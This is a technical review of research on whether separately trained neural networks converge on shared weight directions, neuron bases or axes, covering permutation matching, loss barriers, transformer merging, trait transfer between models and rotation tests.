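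Training on random labels produced the same set, slightly distorted, so the patterns depend little on what the network learns to recognise. They probably come from the statistics of images and the design of convolutional layers. When Guth and Ménard froze the kernels to the first five eigenvectors and their negatives, and trained only the weights that combine channels, they recovered most of the original performance. Since frozen random kernels can also work well, this result is weak evidence that these particular eigenvectors are special.

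*Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters* (2022) initialised new networks using kernel covariances from trained ones and found a benefit in almost all cases, but noted that kernels of size 3 have very little structure to transfer. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) describes a stronger hypothesis, due to Babaiee and co-authors, that in layers that apply one kernel to each channel separately, individual kernels tend towards a few universal shapes, whatever the dataset, architecture or depth. Agreement on individual shapes would be more specific than agreement on the directions that span them.

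Kaushik and colleagues repeated their kernel test on 20 public StyleGAN2 image generators, a few of them fine-tuned. They projected nine of the 13 layers considered, kept 90 per cent of the variance, and left the target model out. Across 18 generators, the mean Inception Score, which rewards recognisable and varied images, fell from 3.208 to 3.204 after projection. Including the target model made no real difference. Individual images changed more than the mean score did. Given the same random input, the original and rebuilt generators produced images with a similarity of about 20 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of 10 per cent of the full brightness range.

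### Hidden layers before and after alignment

Ordinary weight matrices are a harder test, because the order of the hidden neurons matters. Kaushik and colleagues analysed 20 networks, each trained from random weights to generate a single 3D shape as a cloud of points. They projected 18 of 22 matrices onto shared directions that kept 95 per cent of the variance. The average distance between the generated points and the true shape rose from 0.051 to 0.087, with a standard deviation of 0.080, so a few rebuilt shapes were probably much worse than the rest.

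The examples they show come from models used to compute the directions, and they give no separate results for models left out. They also do not report how many directions were needed to reach the 95 per cent. These omissions matter because if each of the 20 networks used ten directions of its own, a basis of 200 directions would reproduce all the networks perfectly, although they shared no directions.

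Guth and Ménard handled hidden layers by aligning the activations first. Let φ(x) and φ′(x) be the activations that enter a given layer in two networks. They found the orthogonal matrix A that minimises the average of

‖Aφ(x) − φ′(x)‖²

over the inputs x. If φ′(x) is close to Aφ(x), a neuron with incoming weights w in the first network does the same job as one with weights Aw in the second. They could then compare the leading eigenvectors of the two layers' weight covariances. The fit uses only the activations that enter the layer, so it doesn't force the layer's own weights to agree.

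The eigenvectors matched without alignment in the first layer, where the inputs are pixels, but only after alignment in the second. Once aligned, two networks trained on ImageNet starting from different random weights had similar leading eigenvectors. Networks trained on different sets of photographs also had similar eigenvectors over a range of layers, but the similarity decreased towards the output, where the weights become specific to each set of classes.

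Unlike the kernel patterns, these eigenvectors depended on what the network learned. Guth and Ménard scored similarity on a scale where 0 corresponds to a random rotation and 1 is roughly the maximum possible with a finite number of neurons. Networks trained on true labels scored only about 0.2 when compared with networks trained on random labels. Two networks trained on different random labels had similar eigenvectors up to the fifth layer, so random labels seem to lead to a shared solution of their own.

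This is the most direct evidence that independently trained networks share weight subspaces in hidden layers, but the size of the agreement is hard to judge for individual eigenvectors. The plots that compare them reach their darkest shade at five times the chance level, so in a space of 512 dimensions every cosine above 0.22 looks the same. The agreement also depends on fitting a rotation for each pair of networks. This rotation has about 131,000 degrees of freedom for a layer with 512 input channels, and engineers would have to find it before they could use a stored basis for a new network. Since a rotation can mix neurons, the match does not imply that the networks have the same individual neurons.

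### Shared spectra in language models

Singular values need no alignment, because rotating a matrix on either side changes its singular vectors but not its singular values. Garbers and Oh (2026), in *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining*, compared them in eleven GPT-2-style models that differ in size, language and training text. For each matrix they measured the overall size and the effective rank,

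exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the ith singular value divided by the sum of all of them. A matrix with k equal nonzero singular values has an effective rank of k.

The models followed similar trends with depth. The matrices that write to the residual stream grew almost linearly in size from early to late layers, and their effective rank fell in the last few layers. The trends were weaker for the matrices that read from the stream.

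Matrices with the same singular values can have different singular directions. For example, the diagonal matrices with entries (3, 1) and (1, 3) have the same singular values, but their strongest directions are perpendicular. Garbers and Oh did not compare the directions. They also chose the models for variety rather than independent initialization, so some may be fine-tunes of others.

They tested whether the spectra are useful on their own by initialising a 24-layer model in three ways. All three imitated the sizes of trained matrices, and two also imitated their spectra. After training on about six billion tokens, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was between 21.93 and 22.24, compared with 21.68 when it started from standard random weights. Copying most of the weights of a Chinese GPT-2 model, including their directions, also gave 21.68, and did somewhat better than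 the standard start on Wikipedia text. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences may be noise, but imitating the spectra brought no clear gain.

### The same representation in different orientations

In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) found networks that agree in their hidden activations but not in their strongest weight directions. They trained 15 networks with 128 hidden neurons each to add numbers modulo 97. Each input is two lists of 97 entries, both with a single 1. For every pair of networks, they compared the subspaces spanned by the 60 strongest directions of the first weight matrix. The mean cosine of the principal angles was 0.466, slightly below the 0.487 they measured for random subspaces.

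The figure for random subspaces matches the theoretical value for 60 dimensions out of 194, the number of inputs, so the comparison was apparently on the input side. Because all networks have the same input axes, a different order of the hidden neurons can't explain the lack of overlap.

Mehendale and Chopra next used the training inputs to fit a rotation from one network's hidden activations to another's, then fed the rotated activations into the second network's output matrix. This gave the correct answer 95.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.0 per cent without the rotation, chance level for 97 possible answers. The procedure failed for untrained networks, networks trained on random labels and networks trained to multiply modulo 97, so the rotation is not flexible enough to create a match by itself.

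The networks represent numbers as waves, with 48 possible frequencies. Each network uses most of them, but the strongest ones differ from run to run because the task treats all frequencies alike. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant modulo 97 preserves all the sums and exchanges the frequencies. In the task that Jeong and colleagues studied, the blocks differ in size, and all 20 of their unrestricted runs favoured the same block.

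Keeping the outputs of these networks within 10 per cent of their original values takes 122 to 127 of the 128 directions. The strongest 60 are therefore only part of the solution, and the low overlap does not mean that each network has its own small subspace. In the one-layer transformers from the same study, 8 to 13 directions of each main matrix are enough after grokking, and the matrix that takes in the numbers relies on about four frequencies. If each run picked its four at random from the 48, two runs would have none in common about 70 per cent of the time, so every run could have a small subspace without the runs sharing one.

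### A common path through the space of predictions

Jialin Mao and co-authors found much broader agreement by comparing networks' predictions instead of their weights. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) describes a network by the probabilities it gives to each of C classes for each of N images. The probabilities for one image add up to 1, so the description has N(C − 1) independent numbers, or 450,000 for 50,000 images in ten classes. Training moves a network through this space, from near-equal probabilities for all classes towards a probability of 1 for each image's correct class.

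A study of hundreds of thousands of networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, found that they stayed close to one low-dimensional manifold, a surface that may be curved, despite differences in architecture, size, training algorithm and random starting point. In Penn Engineering's *The Hidden Geometry of Learning*, Pratik Chaudhari, one of the researchers, estimates that the shared path has about three to five dimensions.

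A convolutional network and a transformer have different weight spaces, so they can't share a weight subspace, however similar their predictions are. Even within one architecture, two networks can make identical predictions at every training step while their weights change very differently. For example, suppose a network with two weights, a and b, computes abx from an input x and is trained in small steps to output x. If it starts at (a, b) = (3, 0), it ends near (3.02, 0.33). If it starts at (0, 3), it ends near (0.33, 3.02). At each step, ab is the same in both runs, so the predictions are identical, but the overall weight changes are 84 degrees apart.

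Chaudhari's proposed explanation would also work if the networks' weights differed. He points out that images of real objects are a tiny part of all possible images, and that people sort them into broad categories that a few features can distinguish. Networks that learn those features would make similar predictions during training, even if they store the features in different parts of their weights.

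## Matching the neurons of independently trained networks

Two networks can make the same predictions, and their activations can even match after a rotation, without the networks sharing any neurons. To test whether separate training runs produce the same neurons, researchers train two networks with the same architecture from different random weights, feed both the same inputs and record every neuron's activations. They then pair each neuron in one network with one neuron in the other so that the activations of paired neurons are as similar as possible. If the networks share a basis, nearly every neuron should have a close match.

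The usual measure of similarity is the correlation between two neurons' activations, which ignores their scale. Suppose networks A and B have three neurons each, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

If we pair A1 with B1 first because 0.9 is the highest value, A2 is left with B2 and the total is 1.9. The best matching pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 2.3. Dividing this total by three gives a permutation correlation of 0.77. Standard algorithms find the best matching exactly, without trying every ordering.

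### An early result: some neurons recur

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) made this comparison in *Convergent Learning*, using four copies of an image network modelled on AlexNet. The copies started from different random weights, and each classified between 58.6 and 58.9 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. In the convolutional layers, the researchers counted each channel as one neuron.

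Li and colleagues first matched each neuron to the one it correlated with most in the other network, allowing several neurons to share a match. In the first layer, the best pairs correlated at nearly 1 and the worst at about 0.3. The later convolutional layers also had both close and poor matches, so some features appeared in both networks while others had no counterpart. On average, the first layer matched best and the fourth worst. Replacing correlation with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, left seven of the eight best first-layer pairs unchanged.

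Requiring a one-to-one matching made some pairs much worse. Li and colleagues suggested that the networks may use different numbers of neurons for the same purpose. If one network has six neurons that respond to faces and the other has five, the sixth is matched with an almost unrelated neuron. They concluded that groups of neurons in different networks span similar small subspaces of activity, but the individual axes within those subspaces differ.

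### Straight lines between networks

Later researchers tested the weights directly. They reordered the neurons of one network to match the other, then moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other. The loss barrier for networks A and B is

max L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)),

where L is the loss, θ_A and θ_B are the weights, and the maximum is over all λ between 0 and 1. Entezari and co-authors conjectured that for networks trained with SGD to equal loss, a suitable reordering removes the barrier.

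The order of the neurons matters when averaging the weights of two networks. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), using two neurons with (incoming, outgoing) weights (1, 1) and (−1, 1). A second training run might produce a similar network with the neurons in the opposite order, (−0.9, 1.1) and (1.2, 0.8). Averaging the weights in the given order produces a network that outputs about 0.14x for positive x and 0 for negative x. Swapping the second network's neurons before averaging produces a network within about 1 per cent of the correct function.

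Git Re-Basin, by Ainsworth and co-authors, includes a method that finds such a swap from the weights alone. For a network with one hidden layer, the squared distance between the two sets of weights is smallest when the total inner product of the paired neurons' weights is largest, since reordering does not change the length of either set. Zhang and colleagues write the score for pairing neuron i of one network with neuron j of the other as

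(incoming weights of i) · (incoming weights of j) + (bias of i)(bias of j) + (outgoing weights of i) · (outgoing weights of j).

In the example, keeping the order gives a score of 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, and swapping gives 2 + 2 = 4. In a deeper network, reordering the neurons in one layer changes the scores in the next, so the method goes through the layers repeatedly.

REPAIR, by Jordan and co-authors, corrects the loss of variance that occurs when matched networks are averaged. If the inputs to ReLU of two matched neurons each have variance 1 and correlate at 0.4, their average has a variance of only 0.7. The signal therefore shrinks from layer to layer, and REPAIR rescales the averaged network's activations to undo this. In networks with batch normalisation, which standardises activations using stored means and variances, recomputing those statistics is enough.

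Results from these methods support the conjecture for some networks. Brown and colleagues report that earlier studies found error barriers below 2 per cent for sufficiently wide networks on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the barrier also fell as networks got wider but remained quite large.

### A lower barrier without better matches

Brown and colleagues tested whether wider networks converge on a common basis, as a falling barrier seems to suggest. They trained pairs of ResNet-20 image networks on CIFAR-10, with different random weights and data orders, at widths up to 32 times the standard. For each width, they measured the barrier and the permutation correlation averaged over layers. The barrier fell as the networks grew wider, but the permutation correlation hardly changed and stayed far below 1.

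In theory, infinitely wide networks should match perfectly, since each would start with every possible kind of neuron in the same proportions. The flat curve suggests that practical widths are far from that limit.

Two further experiments point to a different cause. Brown and colleagues averaged the same kinds of networks without reordering any neurons, and the barrier again fell substantially as width increased. Jordan and co-authors had missed this effect because they did not recompute the batch normalisation statistics in that test. Brown and colleagues then averaged a trained network with a random one whose weights had the same norms. Although the random network contains nothing useful, averaging with it reduced accuracy less when the networks were wider.

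Width can produce this result by making noise smaller relative to the signal. Suppose the output is the sum of n neurons, each contributing 1 unit of signal and independent noise with a standard deviation of 5. The signal grows in proportion to n, but the noise grows only with the square root of n. With 100 neurons, the signal is 100 and the noise is 50, or half the signal. With 10,000 neurons, the signal is 10,000 and the noise is 500, or a twentieth of the signal. If the other network's weights act like this noise, the barrier between two wide networks can be low even when their neurons are no more alike than those of narrow networks.

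Reordering the neurons still lowers the barrier at a given width, and the permutation correlation is not zero. But a barrier close to zero does not establish that two networks have the same neurons.

Brown and colleagues also found that two untrained networks had a higher permutation correlation than two trained ones at every width except the smallest. They take this as evidence that trained networks do not converge on a common basis.

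The result shows that training did not raise the permutation correlation, but this does not necessarily mean that training made the networks less similar. The score also depends on how varied the neurons are. If every neuron in a random layer responds to some mixture of two properties of an image, such as its brightness and left-right contrast, a layer of 100 neurons contains almost every possible mixture, so most neurons will have a close match by chance. If the neurons instead respond to random mixtures of 100 unrelated properties, the best match among 100 candidates would typically have a correlation of only about 0.25. Training may therefore lower the score just by giving the neurons more varied roles.

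Each network still depends on its own axes. When Brown and colleagues rotated a layer at random, retraining the later layers did not restore the lost accuracy.

### What makes two runs use the same axes

Brown and colleagues found that the neurons of two separately trained networks match much better if the networks share their first few layers. They trained network A, copied its first blocks into network B, froze them, and trained the rest of B from new random weights. Sharing just two blocks significantly raised the permutation correlation, both in ConvNeXt image networks on CIFAR-10 and in vision transformers on ImageNet. If the reported averages include the frozen blocks, which match perfectly because they are copies, part of this rise is automatic.

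A stitching test supports the result. Brown and colleagues connected the early layers of one network directly to the later layers of the other, without reordering neurons or training a layer to translate between the two. The combined networks made fewer errors when the two originals shared frozen blocks. Stitching also hurt performance less in wider networks, so part of this success may again come from tolerance to noise.

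They had suspected that the residual stream carries the shared axes upward from the frozen blocks. To test this, they made the stream fully linear by removing the nonlinearity after each shortcut in ResNet-20. The results were largely the same as for the normal network, so the stream does not need to be fully linear. The shortcuts may still be responsible, since both versions had them.

Another way to produce agreement is to fix part of every weight matrix. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, study layers whose weights have the form

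F + D ⊙ W.

F and D are the same in every run and stay fixed during training, while W starts at random and is trained. In one version, D contains zeros and ones that determine which entries are trainable, and F fills the remaining entries. Each neuron can then have its own pattern of fixed entries, so the neurons are no longer interchangeable.

Fixing entries at zero removed the exact symmetry, but the barrier between unmatched networks remained high, as in standard networks. When the fixed entries were large random numbers instead, the barrier almost disappeared in fully connected networks on handwritten digits and fell to some degree in ResNets on CIFAR-10. In both kinds of network, pairing each neuron with the neuron in the same position was then nearly as good as the best matching.

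Bürgin and colleagues attribute the difference to how large the trainable weights must be for a neuron to take on a given role. A neuron without input from one pixel can often get similar information from neighbouring pixels, so a few missing inputs hardly restrict what it can do. A large fixed part, by contrast, gives each neuron a starting tendency that only large trainable weights can overcome. Training favours small weights, so the neuron tends to take on a similar role in every run.

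This works only if the fixed parts remain distinguishable on the data. In a layer of 64 neurons with inputs that vary along two dimensions, many neurons have nearly the same fixed part, and averaging two trained networks lowered accuracy by 46.4 points. The drop was 15.7 points with 8 dimensions and 6.1 with 32. Another drawback is that networks dominated by their fixed weights cannot approximate certain functions well, as Bürgin and colleagues prove.

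### Matching transformers with permutations

Transformers are harder to match because their parts allow different changes of axes. Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, compared all ten pairs of five MultiBERTs, copies of the language model BERT that differ in their random starting weights and data order. They found the matches using activations on 100,000 sentences from books and measured the barrier on Wikipedia text.

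The MLP neurons can be matched layer by layer, but attention requires two steps. Verma and Elbayad first found the best matching of coordinates for every pair of heads, then used the resulting scores to match the heads themselves. With the MLP neurons already matched, averaging the attention weights directly gave a barrier of 4.31. Matching coordinates while keeping the heads in their original order lowered it to 4.13, and matching the heads as well lowered it to 3.71, so most of the barrier remained.

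After matching, the average correlation was no higher than 0.3 in any layer. At a correlation of 0.3, one neuron explains only 9 per cent of the variance of its partner. Some of this agreement may be due to chance, since each MLP neuron in BERT has 3,072 possible matches.

Matching the coordinates of the residual stream raised the barrier from 4.95, with the coordinates in their original order, to between 7.34 and 7.58, depending on which layers' activations were used to compute the permutation. Verma and Elbayad point out that all layers must share one permutation, which leaves little freedom. This cannot be the whole explanation, because computing separate permutations throughout the network raised the barrier to 9.38, although these permutations no longer preserve the function.

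The models' stream coordinates may still disagree despite the success of the original order, since a barrier of 4.95 is still very large. The stream's axes can rotate freely, so the two models may also differ by a general rotation, which no reordering of coordinates can undo.

### Rotations and learned alignments

Rotations are easy to fit inside an attention head. Zhang and colleagues look for the rotation R that brings one model's query and key matrices closest to the other's, by minimising

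‖RᵀW_Q − W_Q′‖² + ‖RᵀW_K − W_K′‖².

If W_QW_Q′ᵀ + W_KW_K′ᵀ has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, the solution is R = UVᵀ. The same method applies to the value and output matrices, while the MLP neurons are matched by permutation.

This brought two vision transformers closer together in weight space than permutations alone did, but it barely helped to merge them. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a simple average rose from 7.6 to 10.2 per cent, about what random guessing achieves. With the best merging method they tried, accuracy rose from 32.1 to 32.5 per cent. Most of their language models were fine-tunes of a common base, so those results are not a test of independent training.

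Alignments that minimise the loss work far better than alignments that minimise distance. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, combined permutations with rotations and other invertible changes of axes, and found the first low- and zero-barrier paths between independently trained vision transformers and GPT-2 models. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended the approach to larger models. They pick a random point on the line between the two models, measure the loss there, and adjust the changes of axes to reduce it. Whereas the method of Theus and colleagues transforms one model, theirs transforms both:

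| Pair of models | No matching | Weight matching | Learned, one model | Learned, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 6.57 | 6.50 | 2.00 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

The numbers are loss barriers. For Pythia-160M, a barrier of 6.28 means the perplexity at the worst point is about 530 times that of the original models. Weight matching made little difference and sometimes did harm, even though it included a rotation of the residual stream. Li and Shen prove that transforming one model can always achieve the same effect as transforming both, so transforming both apparently just makes the optimisation easier.

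The learned barriers are low partly because the changes of axes were tuned to text like the test text. Li and Shen fitted the changes on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barrier on other articles from the same collection. The changes cannot affect the two original models, whose perplexities for Pythia-160M stay near 71 and 65. But a mixture of 90 per cent of one model and 10 per cent of the other has a perplexity of 45, so the fitting has evidently adapted the mixtures to WikiText. The loss rises by about 0.6 between that mixture and the worst point on the line, which is more than three times the reported barrier.

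Averaging also makes the model much less accurate on other tests, even after alignment. On SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the original Pythia-1B scored 83.9 per cent, the plain average 35.5 and the aligned average 64.4. On ARC-Easy, a second set, the original scored 56.7 per cent and the aligned average 37.2, where guessing would score about 25. For two versions of the 7-billion-weight model OLMo, the barrier after alignment was still 1.53.

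Li and Shen interpret their results as evidence that networks converge in weight space as well as in what they represent. But the results provide little evidence about individual neurons, because the learned changes act on the residual stream and the insides of attention heads, where the architecture has no preferred axes. A rotation of Pythia-160M's 768-dimensional stream alone has 294,528 free angles. The MLP neurons, which do have a privileged basis, keep the pairing from weight matching, and a low loss barrier does not show that the paired neurons are alike.

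*Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (Maurya, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) avoids choosing axes in attention by merging the product of the query and key matrices instead of the matrices themselves, and doing the same for the value and output matrices. If two heads are identical except that the second has queries three times as large and keys a third as large, both compute the same function. Averaging their queries and keys separately makes the attention scores a third too large, while averaging the products gives the correct scores.

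Their method merges the components in order and adjusts each one to the activations it will receive from the parts already merged. It combined 20 fine-tuned vision transformers into one model with an average accuracy of 80.1 per cent, compared with 74.5 for the best competing method and 89.8 for the separate models. But all 20 were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, so the result does not show that the method can merge independently trained networks.

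### Trait transfer and shared starting weights

Researchers can easily be wrong about whether models started independently. PolyPythia is a public set of Pythia models that differ in their random seeds, and some of them were meant to differ only in their starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, discovered that these models had not used different seeds for their starting weights, and trained replacements. Any study that used the faulty models to compare different starting weights was comparing models with the same starting weights.

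Tang and colleagues needed independent models to study subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through apparently unrelated data. They fine-tuned a teacher model to prefer a particular animal and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers can acquire the same preference. Cloud and co-authors, who discovered the effect, had attributed it to shared starting weights. If the student and teacher start with the same weights, a small step toward imitating the teacher's outputs also moves the student's weights in the direction the teacher's moved. Cloud and co-authors did not find transfer between models with different starting weights.

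In the October 2026 study, Tang and colleagues varied what the pretrained models had in common. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student, trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The gains below are medians over the successful runs, in percentage points, relative to a matched control:

| Shared by teacher and student | Pythia-160M: successes | Gain | OLMo-1B: successes | Gain |
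|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

For Pythia, "pretraining data" means the order of the data, and for OLMo it means the collection of texts. Transfer succeeded far more often than chance in every row, so it requires neither shared starting weights nor shared data. In Pythia, sharing starting weights made transfer much more common and stronger, but sharing only the data order had little effect on how often it succeeded. The OLMo models showed no such advantage for shared starting weights.

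The Pythia result suggests that the starting weights can still affect a network after long pretraining on data in a different order. This would fit Belrose and Scherlis's finding that training leaves many directions in a small network unchanged. But Tang and colleagues did not compare individual neurons, and the OLMo result shows that the effect is not general.

Transfer between models with different starting weights does not require a common basis inside the networks either. It also occurred between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, and between Pythia models of different sizes. The numbers themselves can carry part of the signal, and a number means the same thing in every model's output, whatever basis the model uses internally. Tang and colleagues generated new sequences by drawing each number independently, keeping only how often the teacher used it. These sequences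 preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer when teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, and 5 to 36 per cent for OLMo.

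## Rotation tests: are the native axes special?

To interpret a matching score, we need to know what arbitrary axes would have scored. We can find out by rotating one network's activations and computing the score again. A rotation preserves all distances and angles between activation vectors, so the activations keep the same information and geometry, and only the axes change. If a result gets worse after the rotation, it depended on the original axes.

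Suppose one neuron responds only to cats and another only to dogs, so a cat produces the activations (1, 0) and a dog produces (0, 1). After a rotation by 45 degrees, these become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The distance between them is still 1.41, and a later layer could still separate them, but each axis now responds to both animals.

### Rotating a layer and retraining the rest

Brown and colleagues used rotations to test whether a network can work with other axes. They started from a convolutional network that classified 92 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They multiplied the first layer's pre-activations by a random rotation matrix, froze the layer in that state, and retrained all the later layers on the same images. They then did the same to the second layer, with the first still frozen, and so on through the network. With two layers frozen, the rest of the network receives

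σ(O₂A₂σ(O₁A₁x)),

where A₁ and A₂ are the trained layers, O₁ and O₂ are the rotations and σ is the activation function.

The error was still considerably higher after retraining, and it rose further as more layers were frozen. It was about as high as when the frozen layers had untrained random weights. Rotating and freezing one layer at a time also raised the error, especially for deeper layers.

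The rotated layers still computed mixtures of learned features, but they were hardly more useful than random layers. This is probably because rotation changes where the activation function cuts off the signal. Suppose a neuron's bias keeps its output at zero except on images of fur. A random rotation mixes its pre-activation with those of all the other neurons in the layer, and a ReLU then sets the mixture to zero at a point unrelated to fur.

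Experiments with unusual activation functions also suggest that the nonlinearity determines which directions are special. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* uses activation functions built to single out directions other than the neuron axes. After training, the activations clustered around those directions rather than the neuron axes.

Brown and colleagues' result rules out the idea that any basis would work. It does not show that the network needs one particular basis, because a random rotation tests only a typical basis, and good alternatives may be rare. For example, the four-neuron network that reproduces two inputs has two exact solutions, which differ only by a rotation of the pre-activations and a change of scale. A random rotation would almost never turn one into the other. Brown and colleagues also conclude that the basis matters but that no single basis is required, and they base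 the second claim on the poor match between separately trained networks.

### A rotated copy as the baseline

Khosla and Williams tested whether separately trained vision networks have more similar axes than chance would produce. Their soft matching score also works for networks of different sizes. If r_ij is the correlation between neuron i of one network and neuron j of the other, the score is the largest possible value of

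Σ P_ij r_ij.

The shares P_ij must be nonnegative and add up to 1/N for each of the N neurons in the first network and to 1/M for each of the M neurons in the second. If the networks are the same size, this gives the permutation correlation. Otherwise, some neurons divide their share among several partners.

A simpler score would match every neuron independently to its best partner, but it would make large networks look similar to everything. Khosla and Williams give the example of two small networks with nothing in common and a large one that contains the neurons of both. Under the simpler score, each small network matches the large one perfectly. The soft matching score is 0.5 because half of the large network's neurons have no counterpart in the small one.

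Khosla and Williams then rotated one network's activations by increasing amounts, using fractional powers Q^α of a random rotation Q. These leave the axes unchanged at α = 0 and rotate them fully at α = 1. For two ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights, the score fell steadily as α increased, in both an early and a late layer. The score also fell with α when they compared ResNet-20 with VGG-16, and a network trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on CIFAR-100. The native axes therefore agreed better than random ones, although they note that the bases are "obviously not identical".

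This result and Brown and colleagues' seem to conflict, but both can be correct because they use different baselines. Brown and colleagues also trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and found that two trained networks match less well than two untrained ones. Both results would hold if, for example, two trained networks scored 0.4, the score dropped to 0.3 when one of them was rotated, and two untrained networks scored 0.5.

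For a question about axes, the rotated copy is a better baseline than an untrained network because it keeps everything the network has learned and changes only the axes. An untrained network also differs in how varied its neurons are. As a check, one could rotate an untrained network too. If its weights are independent draws from a normal distribution, rotating the pre-activations gives another equally likely draw, so the score should not change on average.

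Part of the drop that Khosla and Williams measured could come from a response that all neurons share. After a ReLU, activations are never negative. If all neurons respond more strongly to high-contrast images, every neuron in one network correlates positively with every neuron in the other. A random rotation reverses the sign of this shared response on about half of the axes, which lowers the score even if no neuron had a particular counterpart in the other network.

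### Twelve language models

The residual stream of a transformer is a harder case because the whole stream can be rotated without changing the network's function. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested the stream's axes in 12 models with up to 3 billion weights from the GPT-2, LLaMA, Gemma, Qwen, Pythia and Mamba families. Mamba models don't use attention, but they also have a residual stream.

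They fed 627 sentences to each model and averaged the activations over the words of each sentence. For each coordinate of a target model, they used 60 per cent of the sentences to find the source model coordinate with the strongest correlation, positive or negative. They then measured the correlation of each pair on sentences they had set aside, and averaged the results over all target coordinates. Several target coordinates can share a partner, so wide source models tend to score higher, but rotating a model does not change its width.

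De Varda and colleagues calculated the score for three sets of axes: the native ones, random rotations of them, and the best rotation they could find. They searched for the best rotation by writing it as exp(S), where S is a matrix with Sᵀ = −S, and adjusting S by gradient descent. Every such exponential is a rotation, so S needed no further constraint. The search started from the native axes and may have missed rotations with higher scores.

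Across 12 pairs of models, each including Pythia-160M, the average score was 0.27 in native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The native axes scored higher in every pair. The pair with a second Pythia-160M, which had a different random seed, scored highest at 0.30, but rotation lowered its score by about as much as it did for the other pairs. Sharing an architecture therefore made the models more similar overall without making their axes noticeably more special.

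De Varda and colleagues also compared the coordinates with brain scans and with properties of language. The scans came from nine people who had read the same sentences, and the targets were voxels (small volumes of tissue) in the brain's language areas. The language tests covered the endings of made-up words, grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and true and false category statements such as "caterpillars, and other insects" or "caterpillars, and other gems". Two further tests used as targets people's ratings of words for six senses and for three aspects of emotion.

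| Target | Native score minus rotated score | Cases with a positive difference |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain scans, 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain scans, 243 sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Word categories | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

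The brain correlations are tiny, at 0.065 and 0.071 in the native axes, but the scans are very noisy. Even for the most reliable voxels, one person's responses to the same sentences in two sessions correlated at only 0.09 to 0.13 on average. Rotation reduced the native correlation by 17 per cent in one experiment and 27 per cent in the other.

Readouts are also sparser in the native axes. De Varda and colleagues fitted linear formulas that predict a property, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, from all the coordinates of a layer. In every model, more of the formula's weight fell on a few coordinates in the native axes than after a random rotation.

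### How far the native axes are from the optimum

For every target and every model, the best rotation scored higher than the native axes. In the brain comparison with all language voxels, the scores for random, native and optimal axes were 0.037, 0.044 and 0.057 in one experiment and 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067 in the other. In both, the native score is about a third of the way from random to optimal. De Varda and colleagues report larger gaps for the other targets, and they call the native axes "partially canonical" because they are neither arbitrary nor the best available.

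Rotating one axis until it tracks a single language property is much the same as fitting a linear formula for that property, and such formulas usually work well in language models. One rotation fitted to all 16 tasks at once reached correlations between 0.58 and 0.78, about as high as separate rotations did. This is unsurprising, since the tasks involve only 23 variables and each model has at least 768 axes. The gap between the native axes and the best rotation shows that the models have clear directions for these properties but no dedicated coordinate for each one. A large gap in the comparison between models is more informative about the basis as a whole, because the rotation there has to align hundreds of axes at once.

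In vision and hearing networks, Khosla and other co-authors found native axes much closer to the optimum. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may require each hidden state to carry many kinds of information at once, which would favour mixed coordinates. The difference could also come from where the axes were measured, since convolutional layers have a coordinate-wise activation function and the residual stream does not. A fair comparison would therefore use the MLP neurons of language models.

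### A small but consistent effect

If native and random axes were equally good, the chance that all 12 pairs would differ in the same direction would be 1 in 2,048. This is strong evidence against pure chance, but the 12 pairs are not independent, because they all include Pythia-160M and any peculiarity of its coordinates would affect every pair. The comparisons with brain scans and language properties do not have this weakness. De Varda and colleagues also report probabilities below 10⁻⁶⁰ for the steady decline with increasing rotation. These should not be taken literally, because the calculation treats 11 points along the same gradual rotations as separate observations.

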